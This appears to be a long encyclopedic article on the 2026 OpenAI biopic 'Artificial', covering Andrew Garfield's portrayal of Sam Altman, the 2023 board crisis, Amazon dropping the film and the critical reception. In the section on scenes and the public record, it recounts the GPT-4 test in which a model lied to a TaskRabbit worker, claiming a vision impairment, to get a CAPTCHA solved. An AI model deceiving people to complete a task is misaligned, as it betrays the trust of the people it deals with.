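# Andrew Garfield as Sam Altman in "Artificial": the performance, the interviews and the Oscar talk

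## The film, the events behind it and its two festival premieres

*Artificial* is a 2026 biographical comedy drama about OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. Andrew Garfield plays Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Luca Guadagnino, whose earlier films include *Call Me by Your Name* and *Challengers*, directed the film from a screenplay by Simon Rich, a novelist who has also written for *Saturday Night Live*. Rich had only one previous feature credit, the 2020 comedy *An American Pickle* (Cremona, *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Challengers director*, 2026). Guadagnino and Rich also produced the film, with David Heyman, Jeffrey Clifford and Jennifer Fox, on a budget of about $40 million. Damon Albarn, the singer of Blur, wrote the score.

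The film centers on five days in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, and by November 22 he was chief executive again. The official synopses differ on how much else the film covers. The September version covers only Altman's removal and the days before it. The November version, released with the trailer and printed in Flickering Myth's *Andrew Garfield is OpenAI’s Sam Altman in trailer for Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial* (2026), begins with a scientific breakthrough by Geoffrey Hinton and describes "a two decade artificial intelligence arms race". This broader account is probably more accurate, since Dellinger (2026) reports in *The Reviews Are In*, a round-up of the first reactions, that the film follows Altman both before and during the crisis.

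Most of the main characters founded OpenAI or helped to run it. Yura Borisov plays Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder and chief scientist who turned against Altman and sat on the board that dismissed him. Monica Barbaro plays Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had also raised concerns about Altman and became interim chief executive. Cooper Hoffman plays Greg Brockman, another co-founder, who chaired the board and quit the company in support of Altman. Ike Barinholtz plays Elon Musk, also a co-founder, who had left five years before the board removed Altman. Musk later sued the company for putting profit ahead of safety, and in May 2026 a jury found that he had brought his claims too late.

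Hinton's connection is looser. He is a pioneer of neural networks, the technology underlying ChatGPT, and he supervised Sutskever's doctorate at the University of Toronto. Mark Rylance plays Hinton, though the first trailer used only his voice, according to *Amazon Buried the ChatGPT Movie Months After Its $50 Billion Deal* (Strange, 2026). The cast also includes Jason Schwartzman, Cooper Koch, Billie Lourd, Zosia Mamet and Chris O'Dowd.

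### The 2023 removal

Altman, Musk, Sutskever, Brockman and seven others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Musk resigned in 2018, and Altman became chief executive the following year. OpenAI created a for-profit company to raise money, capped what investors could earn from it, and kept it under the control of the nonprofit's board.

This structure let a handful of people dismiss the head of a company worth some $80 billion. The founders had meant to keep investors from controlling OpenAI, so even Microsoft, which had committed $10 billion in cash and computing credits, held only a minority stake in the for-profit company. The bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director without warning or a formal meeting. Three resignations had shrunk the board to six, so four votes were enough. The six directors were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo (the chief executive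 of the question-and-answer site Quora), the policy researcher Helen Toner and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its success widened an old split between staff who wanted to build a business and staff who worried about safety, camps that Altman had called "tribes" in a 2019 email. By the autumn of 2023 the quarrel had become personal. Altman was seeking billions from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a chip venture, and Sutskever and his allies thought he was using OpenAI's name improperly. In October Altman reduced Sutskever's role, and Sutskever took his case to other directors. At the board's request, he and others compiled about 70 pages of annotated messages and documents, in which they accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. The public learned of the dossier only in April 2026, from an investigation by *The New Yorker*.

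The board dismissed Altman at about noon, California time, on Friday, November 17. He was in Las Vegas for the Grand Prix and learned of the decision on a video call five to ten minutes before it took effect. Sutskever told Brockman within half an hour, and the board announced the dismissal about thirty minutes later. The board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". An internal memo ruled out "malfeasance". Murati took over, Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers resigned after him.

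On Saturday investors began pressing for Altman's return. *The Verge* reported that the directors agreed in principle to resign and take him back, then missed the deadline. Meanwhile, Altman had gathered lawyers, former staff and a communications consultant at his San Francisco home to plan his reinstatement. On Sunday he and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati herself wanted both men back, but the board replaced her with another interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch.

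That appointment set off the staff revolt. On Monday, November 20, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research team, and 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and he publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal three days after defending it to the staff. Besides loyalty, employees may have had a financial motive for signing, because the crisis had put at risk a share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

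The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday, and by Wednesday, November 22, Altman had his job back. Neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat at that point, and Altman agreed to an investigation into his conduct. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman of an interim board that also included the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo. D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors behind the dismissal who kept a seat.

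The law firm WilmerHale carried out the investigation, and in March 2024 OpenAI announced its conclusion that Altman's behavior "did not mandate removal". He rejoined the board along with three new directors. OpenAI released no written report, so outsiders cannot tell what the lawyers found or how they weighed it. Two months later Toner gave the fullest public account of the former board's case. She said that Altman had withheld information from directors about the release of ChatGPT and his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund, that he had misinformed them about the company's safety processes, and that two executives had complained to the board of "psychological abuse". The sequence of events is well established, but how far Altman misled his board is still in dispute.

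### From Amazon MGM to Neon

The trade press reported in June 2025 that Guadagnino would direct *Artificial* for Amazon MGM Studios, with Garfield, Barbaro and Borisov in talks. Garfield signed on in mid-July. Shooting began on July 30 in San Francisco's Dolores Park, moved to Turin and finished in October. Rylance joined the cast in September.

In February 2026, with the film in post-production, Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership worth $50 billion. Amazon still had the film on its schedule in early May, when Page Six Hollywood (2026) reported that the studio was aiming for early 2027 to avoid *The Social Reckoning*, Aaron Sorkin's sequel to *The Social Network*, which Sony had set for October 9. The films would have been compared anyway, because Garfield made his name in *The Social Network*. On June 19, news broke that Amazon MGM would not release *Artificial*.

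Little is publicly known about Amazon's motive beyond a spokesperson's statement, which Hibbs quoted in *OpenAI CEO biopic Artificial from Luca Guadagnino confirms release date* (2026). The spokesperson expressed admiration for Guadagnino and a wish to keep working with him, and said the film "will be better served if it were released by a different studio", but did not explain why. *The New York Times* reported that Guadagnino was "shocked" because Amazon had supported the film until then.

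Everything beyond this is inference, and most of it concerns the OpenAI deal. Cheng and Loving (2026), in *Amazon MGM Dumps a Sam Altman Biopic*, noted that the company had offered no reason and that Hollywood was bound to be suspicious. Ma's opinion column, *Amazon’s decision to dump Sam Altman movie Artificial absolutely stinks*, pointed directly to the $50 billion. The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that has just tied itself to OpenAI on that scale has an obvious interest in not releasing an unflattering film about OpenAI's chief executive, and people who knew the project were already describing it as unflattering. A source told Page Six Hollywood in May that neither Altman nor Musk came across as particularly sympathetic. ChatAI's *Sam Altman Biopic ‘Artificial’ Loses Amazon Backing Before Release* (2026), which summarizes reporting by *Variety*, cites an insider who predicted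 that these were the two characters audiences would "like the least". It also mentions that several test screenings had gone well, which makes it harder to believe that Amazon simply thought the film was bad.

The timing is less damning than some accounts suggested, however. Several said the withdrawal came days after the deal, but Welch (2026), in *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon’s Decision*, and Ma both put the deal in February, about four months before the withdrawal. Amazon was still planning a release for much of that time. The subject can't have surprised the studio either, since ChatAI reports that Amazon had reviewed versions of the script before Guadagnino was attached. This doesn't clear Amazon, because executives may have grown nervous only once they saw a nearly finished film, or once the partnership was further along. But the case that the deal killed the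 film rests only on circumstantial evidence and a plausible motive.

Some commentators suggested a more personal reason for Amazon's decision: a favor between Altman and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder and executive chair. The two are friends, and Altman attended Bezos's wedding in Italy in 2025. The Blaze reported the speculation and added that no public evidence connected the friendship to the decision.

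Altman has denied any part in it. When *Vanity Fair* asked whether he, or anyone acting for him, had spoken to Amazon about the film, he answered, "I did not, and I don't know of anyone else who did" (Stern, *Sam Altman Reacts to Andrew Garfield’s ‘Artificial’ Imitation*, 2026). He also said that he had never discussed it with Bezos. The denial is specific, and nothing on the public record contradicts it. But it does not remove the main suspicion, because Amazon would not have needed a request from Altman to see that the film might embarrass a business partner.

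The producers had begun looking for a new distributor before the news broke, and showed the film to other studios on June 18. A24, Focus Features, Netflix, Neon and Warner Bros. Clockwork were among the companies that considered it. By June 21 Netflix, A24 and Focus had all passed, and the streaming and distribution company Mubi seemed the most likely buyer. The three refusals slightly support the idea that *Artificial* was hard to sell regardless of a studio's dealings with OpenAI, but studios turn down finished films for many reasons. On June 30, eleven days after the public learned that the film had lost its distributor, the American independent distributor Neon bought the worldwide rights.

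### Premieres and release dates

Neon brought the film forward into 2026. *Artificial* had its world premiere at the New York Film Festival on Monday, October 5, the same day Altman's denial appeared in the press. The London premiere followed on Sunday, October 11, as a gala screening at the BFI London Film Festival. The two screenings fell on either side of October 9, the date Amazon had once been keen to avoid. Some British coverage centered on the London event, but The Upcoming's *London Film Festival 2026* (2026), a review dated October 11, describes the film as stopping in London just after its world premiere in New York. Guadagnino had presented a seven-hour documentary, *Joie de Vivre*, in Venice only a month before.

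The film opens in selected US cinemas on December 25. The title of the November trailer, as posted by Flickering Myth, gives January 8, 2027 for the wide release. The film opens in the United Kingdom and Ireland on January 22, 2027, a date that Hibbs reported in September and that The Movie Waffler's *New Trailer for Luca Guadagnino’s ARTIFICIAL, Starring Andrew Garfield* (2026) still gave in November.

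## How the script presents Altman

According to festival reviews, *Artificial* covers about twenty years, with Altman's 2023 removal as its climax. The film follows Sutskever from the start, and Altman enters the story twelve years in, when he recruits Sutskever.

### From Hinton's office to the boardroom

The story opens in Toronto in 2003, when Sutskever, a 17-year-old Russian-born student, walks uninvited into Hinton's office. Adams (2026) writes in *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Spills the Guts of Tech-Creep Sam Altman's OpenAI* that he starts rubbing calculations off the professor's chalkboard with hardly a greeting. According to Yorke (2026) in *'Artificial' Is a Horror Film of Our Horrific Times*, Hinton dismisses him, but Sutskever returns moments later to show what Hinton's research has missed.

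Sutskever's defining trait is that he can't lie. Bautista (2026), in *Reviews*, connects this with the Pinocchio that Sutskever and Hinton hope to build, a puppet that starts out as a tool and might become a real boy if it is honest, good and useful. Rich therefore makes honesty the film's test of character well before Altman appears.

In 2012 the two scientists put their work up for auction. Hinton turns down a higher offer from the Chinese company Baidu because he fears it would use the research in weapons, and Google wins. Google then pays Sutskever a salary but gives him very little encouragement. An executive named John, played by Chris O'Dowd, can't see how the company would make money from AI. Mann (2026), in *Artificial*, picks out a meeting set in November 2014 as one of the best scenes. In it, Sutskever suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to match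 people at most mental work, could arrive in 30 or 40 years. Hinton calls this "dangerous nonsense" and says AGI is at least a century away.

Altman enters at this point with Musk. He needs a scientist of Sutskever's rank, and he wins Sutskever over by listening to him. Over dinner he strokes Sutskever's hand and murmurs his admiration. On a hike he explains that nobody could build the Golden Gate Bridge until engineers learned to make long enough cables, and that OpenAI will make the cables for the future. Cheshire (2026) summarizes the offer in *NYFF 2026* as immense benefits for humanity and wealth for the people who build the technology. When Sutskever joins, Altman embraces him, and The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) notes that Guadagnino moves in on Altman's hand.

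OpenAI starts out in Brockman's apartment, and Altman's task is to hold it together. He microwaves pizza with the engineers and leads the growing staff in chants. Musk leaves, and later so does Dario Amodei, the researcher who went on to found the rival company Anthropic. Altman presents each exit as letting people do what makes them most comfortable. After Musk's departure, he courts Microsoft and chats about cricket with Nadella in an expensive restaurant. Bautista calls him a "social chameleon", and in each of these scenes he shows the other person what they would like to see.

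In the last part of the script, Altman wants growth and then survival. The staff find evidence that ChatGPT has lied to get a task done. Sutskever insists on telling the public, while his colleagues fear a panic that never comes. OpenAI starts to pursue commercial products. Wales (2026) recounts in *Artificial LFF review* that Altman puts profit ahead of safety, which sets him against both Sutskever and Murati, and that he faces accusations of lying and of stirring up division to stay in charge. According to Adams, Sutskever is the last to notice what his friend is doing. The board dismisses Altman, but he confronts Sutskever and the directors and takes the company back. Bautista observes that Altman's facade drops whenever he has the leverage.

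His motives are much less clear. Bautista thinks the audience never really learns them. Wales thinks he wants profit, while Adams sees something closer to self-worship. Profit is a weak explanation if the character is supposed to match the real Altman, who told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he held no equity in OpenAI. A wish to be in charge fits more of what he does on screen. Rich wrote a part that consists largely of tactics and left Garfield to decide how much motive to show behind them.

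### Protagonist, antagonist or second lead

Most reviewers see Sutskever as the film's main character. Bautista calls him the protagonist, Wales says we see the story through his eyes, and Yorke describes him as an innocent who makes a pact with the Devil, who is Altman. People who knew the script had said much the same months earlier. One, quoted in *Explosive OpenAI film features unsympathetic portrayal of Sam Altman* (2026), said Sutskever was the real-life figure who "got most screwed".

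Matt Belloni of the newsletter Puck read a draft of the script before the film came out, and The A.V. Club's *Screenplay for Luca Guadagnino's OpenAI movie reportedly features Elon Musk* relays his account. In that draft, Altman uses Sutskever, sidelines him and finally betrays him. The plot Belloni describes resembles the story of Eduardo Saverin, the co-founder whom Mark Zuckerberg pushes aside in *The Social Network*. Garfield played Saverin in 2010, so he now plays the opposite role in a similar plot.

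*In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed* (Ryan, 2026) instead calls Altman the film's centerpiece and compares the film to *The Wolf of Wall Street*, whose lead is a swindler. The two views can be reconciled. The film site World of Reel reported before the premiere that Sutskever carries the first half and that the focus then moves gradually to Altman. Cheshire likewise finds that Altman's personal power matters more as the showdown approaches.

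ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) argues that Rich meant Sutskever to be the emotional center but gave him a single trait, his focus on the task at hand, and reduced him to a plot device. If so, the weak writing of the hero may be another reason some viewers come away thinking about Altman.

Altman is the script's antagonist. Sutskever wants to build a safe and honest machine, and Altman first gives him the means and then stands in his way. But Altman is also a second lead, because his decisions cause most of what happens from 2015 onward. His friendship with Sutskever keeps him from being a plain villain. *Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificialʼ Is a Sharp, Darkly Comic Drama (LFF)* (Gohil, 2026) finds that the trust between the two men makes their conflict far more interesting than the corporate dispute, and that trust has to be believable. The audience first meets Altman beside Sutskever,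 a lonely man who badly wants someone to agree with him, so it feels Altman's appeal before it has much reason to suspect him.

### What Rich and Guadagnino have said about their aims

Cheshire reports that Rich said at a question-and-answer session after the New York premiere that he had worried about AI ever since a childhood friend warned him of its dangers. In a 2023 essay for *Time*, Rich described a childhood friend who worked at OpenAI and had shown him one of its models writing comedy. This was probably the same friend. If so, Rich's interest in OpenAI began with someone who worked there, before Altman's removal in 2023 made the company a subject for a film.

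A note at the top of the draft Belloni read described the script as "the most accurate portrayal of what has happened to our world and why". The words "and why" commit it to explaining events as well as portraying them accurately. Belloni thought the explanation amounted to an indictment of the reckless culture that turned AI into a business, with Altman as "a liar and a master schemer". Cheshire, who saw the finished film, doesn't find it an indictment and calls it an engaging and often funny portrait of one slice of Silicon Valley.

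Guadagnino explains the theme through San Francisco more than through Altman. In an interview excerpted in The Peoples Movies' *Guadagnino “Unsurprised” At Amazon Dropping New AI Movie*, he recalled silent self-driving cars passing the city's homeless people and fentanyl users, and called this "the perfect image to illustrate the theme". On that account, Altman is the most visible product of a city where people no longer notice those living on the streets.

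The finished film may be harsher than the script Garfield signed up for. World of Reel relays a claim from one of Belloni's sources, who is familiar with Amazon's thinking, that the final version was significantly darker than what Rich had written or Guadagnino had first pitched. The source may well be right, but Amazon had just dropped the film and needed a reason that had nothing to do with OpenAI. Monica Barbaro's comments suggest that the film's mix of comedy and horror was deliberate. In The Playlist's *Monica Barbaro Says Luca Guadagnino’s ‘Artificial’ Is Both A “Madcap Comedy”*, she agrees that it is both, and acknowledges that the material was difficult because of what it says about living people.

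### Four scenes and the public record

*The Hollywood Reporter* called the film "notably faithful" and at times "dutifully chronological", as quoted in mxdwn Movies' *Luca Guadagnino's 'Artificial' Praised For Its Nuanced, Unflattering Portrayal Of Sam Altman* (2026). That seems fair for the order of events, but Rich takes more liberties within individual scenes, including the opening. Hinton has described in interviews how the young Sutskever knocked on his door, took away a paper to read, and came back a week later with a sharp objection to its method. The film shortens the week to a few moments and turns the objection into a ruder performance at the chalkboard.

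In the film, Sutskever burns an effigy at a company retreat to turn his colleagues toward AI that helps humanity, but chants of "Feel the AGI" drown him out. Adams describes Altman getting the entire company to chant those words around campfires and at parties. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that the real Sutskever had commissioned a wooden effigy to represent an AI at odds with human aims, and had burned it at a retreat for OpenAI's leaders. But it also reported that Sutskever led the chant, at the company's 2022 holiday party.

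So the script leaves Sutskever the warning but gives his religious fervor to Altman. Of the changes that can be checked using the reviews, this one affects the portrayal of Altman most, because it makes him the leader of a cult whose best-documented preacher in real life was Sutskever, the film's hero. It also gives some support to Wales, who liked the film but judged its treatment of the two men neither fair nor balanced.

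*Wired* reported in 2016 that Altman, Musk, Brockman and Sutskever were among the guests at a dinner in a Menlo Park hotel in the summer of 2015, where they discussed whether a new laboratory could still compete with Google. Brockman then did much of the recruiting, and Musk has since claimed credit for persuading Sutskever to join. The film gives Musk a part in recruiting Sutskever but presents it mainly as a seduction by Altman, which condenses several months and several people into one relationship. The stroked hand appears to be invented. The speech about bridge cables can't be checked because it is part of a private conversation on a hike.

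The scene about a model that lies almost certainly comes from OpenAI's own safety report on GPT-4, published in March 2023. An outside group testing the model had it ask a worker on the odd-job site TaskRabbit to solve one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and the model answered that it had a vision impairment. As in the film, OpenAI published the episode and no panic followed. The earlier argument, in which Sutskever presses for disclosure against frightened colleagues, is harder to confirm because the report doesn't record who wanted the episode included.

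The first trailer opens with Altman walking into a guarded compound and opening his laptop in a room whose walls are covered with assault weapons, as Strange describes it. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he prepared for disasters as a hobby. He listed guns among his supplies, along with gold, antibiotics, batteries, water and gas masks, and said he had land in Big Sur he could fly to. The film turns the guns into an armory, which is both funny and sinister. The change implies that Altman expects to need defending from other people, which the interview didn't.

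## How Garfield prepared for the role

Rich's script left Garfield to decide what drives Altman, a question that had interested him since *The Social Network*.

### Saverin, Zuckerberg and Hank

David Fincher first considered Garfield for Mark Zuckerberg in *The Social Network*, but cast him as Eduardo Saverin and gave Zuckerberg to Jesse Eisenberg. According to Bautista, Fincher thought Garfield's "emotional access to his core humanity" made him wrong for Zuckerberg. Bautista gives no source, but the explanation fits the film, where Saverin is the friend who gets hurt and Zuckerberg is emotionally distant. In *Artificial*, Garfield plays the sort of man Fincher apparently thought he was too open to play.

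Garfield says the missed part stayed with him. In an interview with Who What Wear (2026), he said Saverin had probably been "the more human person in that relationship" and had left him with "a kind of unmet curiosity" about what it takes to win, which playing the loser couldn't satisfy. He said much the same in a long interview that *Esquire UK* published in August 2026. Del Fabbro's Press Association report on that interview, *Andrew Garfield ‘fascinated’ by psychology of OpenAI tech giant Sam Altman*, quotes him as "fascinated since I missed that opportunity" and now "closer to understanding the drives, the psychology".

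Garfield's more recent role in Guadagnino's *After the Hunt* (2025) was also a useful precedent. He played Hank Gibson, a Yale professor whom a student accuses of sexual assault. Thomas, who interviewed Garfield and his co-star Ayo Edebiri for the British Film Institute, describes how the accusation engulfs the campus. The part relies on the audience liking Garfield, which makes Hank easy to trust and the charge against him harder to accept. Next Best Picture's *How Andrew Garfield Weaponizes His Charm To Astonishing Effect* places the performance among those that make viewers recoil from actors they usually adore.

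Altman needs the same charm to win over both Sutskever and the audience. By the summer of 2025, Guadagnino knew what he could get from Garfield, who was already familiar with the director's way of working. Garfield told Who What Wear that Guadagnino is "so artistically free and kind of radical and punk".

### Casting and research

In June 2025, Jackson reported in *Rumor*, an article for the technology site *eWeek*, that Garfield might play Altman. When Garfield signed on a month later, the press still had no confirmation of his role, and JoBlo's *Andrew Garfield officially signs on to star in Luca Guadagnino’s Artificial* (2025) assumed that he would play Altman and Borisov would play Sutskever. Garfield told Who What Wear that he'd had "a lot of very healthy fear" about taking the part.

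At the New York premiere, Garfield said he had spent two to three months watching footage of Altman and listening to recordings, according to *Artificial star Andrew Garfield tells what he really thinks about Sam Altman*. Shooting began on July 30, so if he did all of this beforehand, he must have started by May, before the trade press named him. He may equally have started around the time of the first reports and continued during the shoot.

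Garfield had many recordings of Altman to draw on. In August 2026 he told *Variety* that Altman is "very, very documented", as quoted in *Andrew Garfield didn't contact Sam Altman ahead of portrayal in Artificial*. Altman had lectured on startups at Stanford in 2014, testified to the Senate in 2023 and given many long podcast interviews. The older recordings would have mattered too, since the character first appears about eight years before Altman's removal in 2023. But in nearly all of this material Altman knows he has an audience. Garfield could learn from it how Altman talks in public, and much less about how he might court a scientist over dinner.

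The Playlist's *Andrew Garfield, Who Plays Sam Altman In ‘Artificial’* (2026) quotes Garfield telling *Esquire UK* that he worked from the script, court transcripts, interviews and research. He finished filming months before the trial of Musk's suit, so the transcripts can't have come from it, and Sutskever's dossier was still secret at that point. Garfield built the character before some of the most detailed evidence about Altman's conduct became public, and had to rely on Rich's reconstruction for much of what went on inside OpenAI.

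The real events were still unfolding while the cast worked. Monica Barbaro told Reuters that the actors would be on set watching two of the people they were playing argue on Twitter. She probably meant Altman and Musk, who argued publicly there in August 2025 over Apple's ranking of their apps. According to Reuters' *Andrew Garfield says OpenAI film ‘Artificial’ turns lens on creators* (2026), Barbaro found this exciting but daunting, because "the truth seems to change every month".

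Garfield told *Variety* that he had been using ChatGPT for his acting work as "a kind of fancy Google". He stopped after he read about the technology for this film and was left "a bit scared", according to AsiaOne's *Andrew Garfield stopped using ChatGPT after playing OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman* (2026).

### The decision not to contact Altman

Garfield never approached Altman before or during the shoot. Explaining why, he first told *Variety*, "I don't have his number. I don't have his email." That is probably not the whole explanation, since five experienced producers could surely have found an address for one of the world's best-known executives, and the crew filmed outside Altman's house. Garfield added that he would be "very excited and curious" to talk, and that Altman could easily reach him.

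Garfield gave a better reason for not meeting Altman later in the same interview. He said he would have loved to meet him, but that he was playing "a version of the character that was written in the script" and that nobody ever fully understands another person. On this view, a meeting wasn't necessary. If Garfield had met Altman and liked him, he might even have found it harder to play him as a manipulator, though he hasn't said so.

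Actors also commonly avoid meeting the people they play when a film lacks its subject's approval, and OpenAI had no connection with *Artificial*. Eisenberg did not meet Zuckerberg until January 2011, on *Saturday Night Live*, months after *The Social Network* opened. Garfield and Altman disagree about whether they saw each other during the San Francisco shoot, according to Stern's *Andrew Garfield Disputes Sam Altman's Claim That They Met While Filming 'Artificial'* (2026).

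### From the recordings to his own version

Garfield says he was attempting an interpretation of Altman. An interpretation builds a character from selected traits, while an imitation closely copies a person's voice and manner. On the SmartLess podcast, Garfield described the part as one of the most powerful people on the planet "or an interpretation of this person". He said he knew nothing about "the interior of his soul" and had to interpret what he saw and read, what the script gave him and what he imagined. In London a month later, he said of the character, "It's not him".

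From August to October, Garfield consistently said he was playing only a version of Altman, which matches how he describes his research. This position is also convenient, because it makes him harder to accuse of getting Altman wrong. PinkNews' *Andrew Garfield ‘really scared’ of backlash to playing Sam Altman* (2026) reports that he told the same podcast he was nervous about the reaction to the film. He said he hoped the film wouldn't make anyone "into a hero or villain".

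Other people, however, noticed how closely he had copied Altman. Will Angus, who plays Dario Amodei, told *Variety* that Garfield had "really nailed" a vocal fry, the low creak a voice makes at the bottom of its range. Angus heard it between lines, when the character seems to be thinking. Picking up a detail like that takes long listening to unscripted talk, because it occurs in Altman's pauses rather than his words. Angus also mentioned the walk and the head movements, and called the effect "spooky". His praise carries limited weight because he has a film to promote, but Altman, who doesn't, also thought Garfield had got the walk right.

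Videos from the set give some idea of how Garfield walks as Altman. Pinkvilla's *Andrew Garfield Turns into Sam Altman* describes him moving slowly outside Altman's home with his hands in his pockets. The Express Tribune's *Andrew Garfield and Monica Barbaro step into Silicon Valley in ‘Artificial’* credits other footage to the celebrity news site TMZ. In that footage, he wears gray and strides up with a group of men around him. His clothes resemble the plain sweaters and T-shirts Altman often wears.

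Garfield says he prepared to play Altman by watching, listening and reading, and he doesn't mention a coach. For his role as the composer Jonathan Larson in *Tick, Tick... Boom!* (2021), by contrast, he had a year to learn to sing, play the piano and dance, with help from the vocal coach Liz Caplan and a team of music producers, according to the Academy. Playing Altman required no new skill of that kind, but it was difficult to make a familiar and fairly undramatic manner hold an audience's attention.

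Garfield seems to have imitated Altman's outward manner while interpreting his inner life for himself. The Express Tribune's *Andrew Garfield used Stanislavski technique and crowdsourcing to play Sam Altman* (2026) links this interpretation to Konstantin Stanislavski, the Russian director who taught actors to work out what a character wants and to look for something comparable in themselves. The crowdsourcing in the title presumably meant asking other people for their impressions of Altman.

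Garfield's remarks to *Esquire UK* fit Stanislavski's method well. He had found a want that he could play in any scene: "With Sam, everything's a game." Garfield said Altman believes he has to win because he is the most "good" person in the contest, and because Musk wins if he doesn't. Italiano (2026), in *Andrew Garfield On Playing Sam Altman*, quotes a similar idea from September, of a "modern emperor" who feels he is the right leader for the moment. Both descriptions give the character a clear conscience, so he can flatter, mislead and outmaneuver people without feeling like a villain. That gives an actor far more to work with than greed would. It may also explain why Bautista came out of the film unsure what Altman wants, since someone with no doubts about himself has little reason to explain himself to others.

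Garfield thought the character also needed "a certain ability to dissociate" from the harm his company might do. He looked for the uglier traits in himself. He told *Esquire UK* that there was something in the character for him to "integrate", because he was so afraid of being it, and he asked where in himself he might find a grifter or an opportunist. The Playlist presents this as his method for playing Altman. Who What Wear relates it to Garfield's views on politics and to Carl Jung's idea of the shadow, the part of the personality that people refuse to recognize as their own. Both readings are fair, since the passage moves quickly from acting to Donald Trump and Nigel Farage. Garfield lists the insults as things anyone might find in themselves, so it would be a mistake to quote them as his description of Altman.

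His interviews also differ on how much he learned. He told *Esquire UK* that he felt closer to understanding such people, while Who What Wear reports that he came away more confused than ever and quotes him saying he can never know the inside of Altman's head. Both accounts can be true if he had worked out a psychology for the character that he could act, without claiming that it was Altman's.

### "Thank God that's over"

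Garfield told *Esquire UK* that he was grateful for such parts but didn't love playing them. "Ultimately I'm like, 'Thank God that's over,'" he said, adding that he had felt this "with Sam and with Hank". He explained that he would much prefer to be community-minded and a good friend. "I love being a cosy guy," he said.

Garfield disliked spending months playing men who put themselves first, after searching his own character for the same impulses. He was as glad to stop playing Hank, who is fictional, as he was to stop playing Altman. *Andrew Garfield Admits He Didn't Love Playing OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (DeFrank, 2026) and other reports led with the remark about Altman, which made it sound like a verdict on him. In January 2026, however, BANG Premier's *Andrew Garfield keeps his love life private* reported from a *Vanity Fair* interview that he had relished making *Artificial* after his experience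 as Saverin.

Exhaustion probably contributed too. Garfield told *Esquire UK* that he was "knackered" after doing three jobs back to back for the first time. On a podcast summarized in The Ankler's *Andrew Garfield Played Sam Altman. Then Came the Peasants’ Revolt*, he said he had pushed himself "beyond what felt healthy".

Garfield had only two weeks between playing Altman and his next part, a farmer called Ploughman who joins the Peasants' Revolt of 1381 in Paul Greengrass's *The Uprising*. He spent them listening to Nina Simone, Billy Bragg and English folk music. Ploughman has no power and very little left to lose, and Garfield told The Ankler that going straight from Altman to him was "great medicine".

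## The performance on screen and how critics judged it

Garfield had told interviewers that he was interpreting Altman, and the critics who saw *Artificial* at the festivals describe a mixture of interpretation and close imitation. They recognized Altman's walk and mannerisms, but wrote more about the charm, which worked on several of them even when they knew what Altman was doing.

### Walk, voice, eyes and hands

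Wales says Garfield doesn't look much like Altman but "really nails" his walk and mannerisms. Gohil also singles out the walk, along with the speech and facial expressions, and says Garfield almost disappears into the role. Much of what impressed Gohil is subtle enough for a viewer to miss. Will Angus noticed a similarly small detail while acting opposite him, the creak in Garfield's voice between lines.

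Critics say less about Garfield's voice, but their accounts of individual scenes suggest it has a wide range. Bautista describes Altman whispering to Sutskever over dinner and later rallying a growing company with chants. Garfield has to sound like the same person whether he is singling out one man or giving a crowd a sense of belonging.

Garfield's performance charmed two critics who disagreed about the film. Bautista, who gave it five stars, writes that viewers can see Altman manipulating everyone and still, like Sutskever, fall for his smile. ScreenAnarchy's Olga Artemyeva, who thought the film largely failed, finds the charm superficial yet natural, so that "you can't help but wish for him to love you". Since the two critics felt the same effect despite their different opinions of the film, the credit probably belongs to Garfield.

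Adams was struck more by the eyes, which have a "Faustian" sparkle, as though Altman had a contract ready to sign. Adams also notices how often the men in the film grab each other by the neck. Altman's behavior fits this pattern when he strokes a hand at dinner and embraces Sutskever, who is joining him. Guadagnino is known for sensual films, but Gohil finds much less sensuality here, and Adams says the only hint of sexuality is that Altman is gay, and that even this feels like snuggling. Garfield seems to play the touching as affection with a purpose. It works on Sutskever because he is not used to affection from colleagues.

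Borisov's Sutskever is an awkward partner for Garfield's Altman to charm. Monica Castillo of The A.V. Club calls the two an entertaining odd couple, describing Altman as a "social gadfly" and Sutskever as stoic-faced, with an impatience that could break out at any bad moment. Bautista contrasts how they speak, saying that Sutskever would rather be technically correct while Altman tells people what they want to hear. Their scenes therefore depend heavily on how Garfield listens and adjusts, because Sutskever will not adapt to Altman.

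Garfield gets fewer of the obvious laughs than Ike Barinholtz, who plays Musk. Gohil credits Barinholtz with some of the funniest moments, and Mann reports that a London audience laughed every time Musk came in. Adams emphasizes Garfield's comedy the most, calling him "serpentine, hilarious and horrific in equal measure". For Adams, the joke is that men with godlike power live like teenagers. They slurp green juice and hold slow-motion parties in their underwear, and Altman presides over them in a band T-shirt. Adams compares the film to *Superbad*, the 2007 comedy about high-school boys trying to get to a party. This kind of comedy requires Garfield to take Altman completely seriously while everything around him looks childish.

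### The final confrontation

Critics differ most on how the performance changes as the film goes on. Bautista sees a facade that drops whenever Altman gains the upper hand. Wales similarly sees a friendly, approachable man who slowly turns into something else. Cheshire emphasizes Altman's personal power, which he considers decisive in the climactic showdown with Sutskever and the board. These accounts are compatible, since Garfield plays Altman as agreeable for much of the film and then shows what purpose the agreeableness served.

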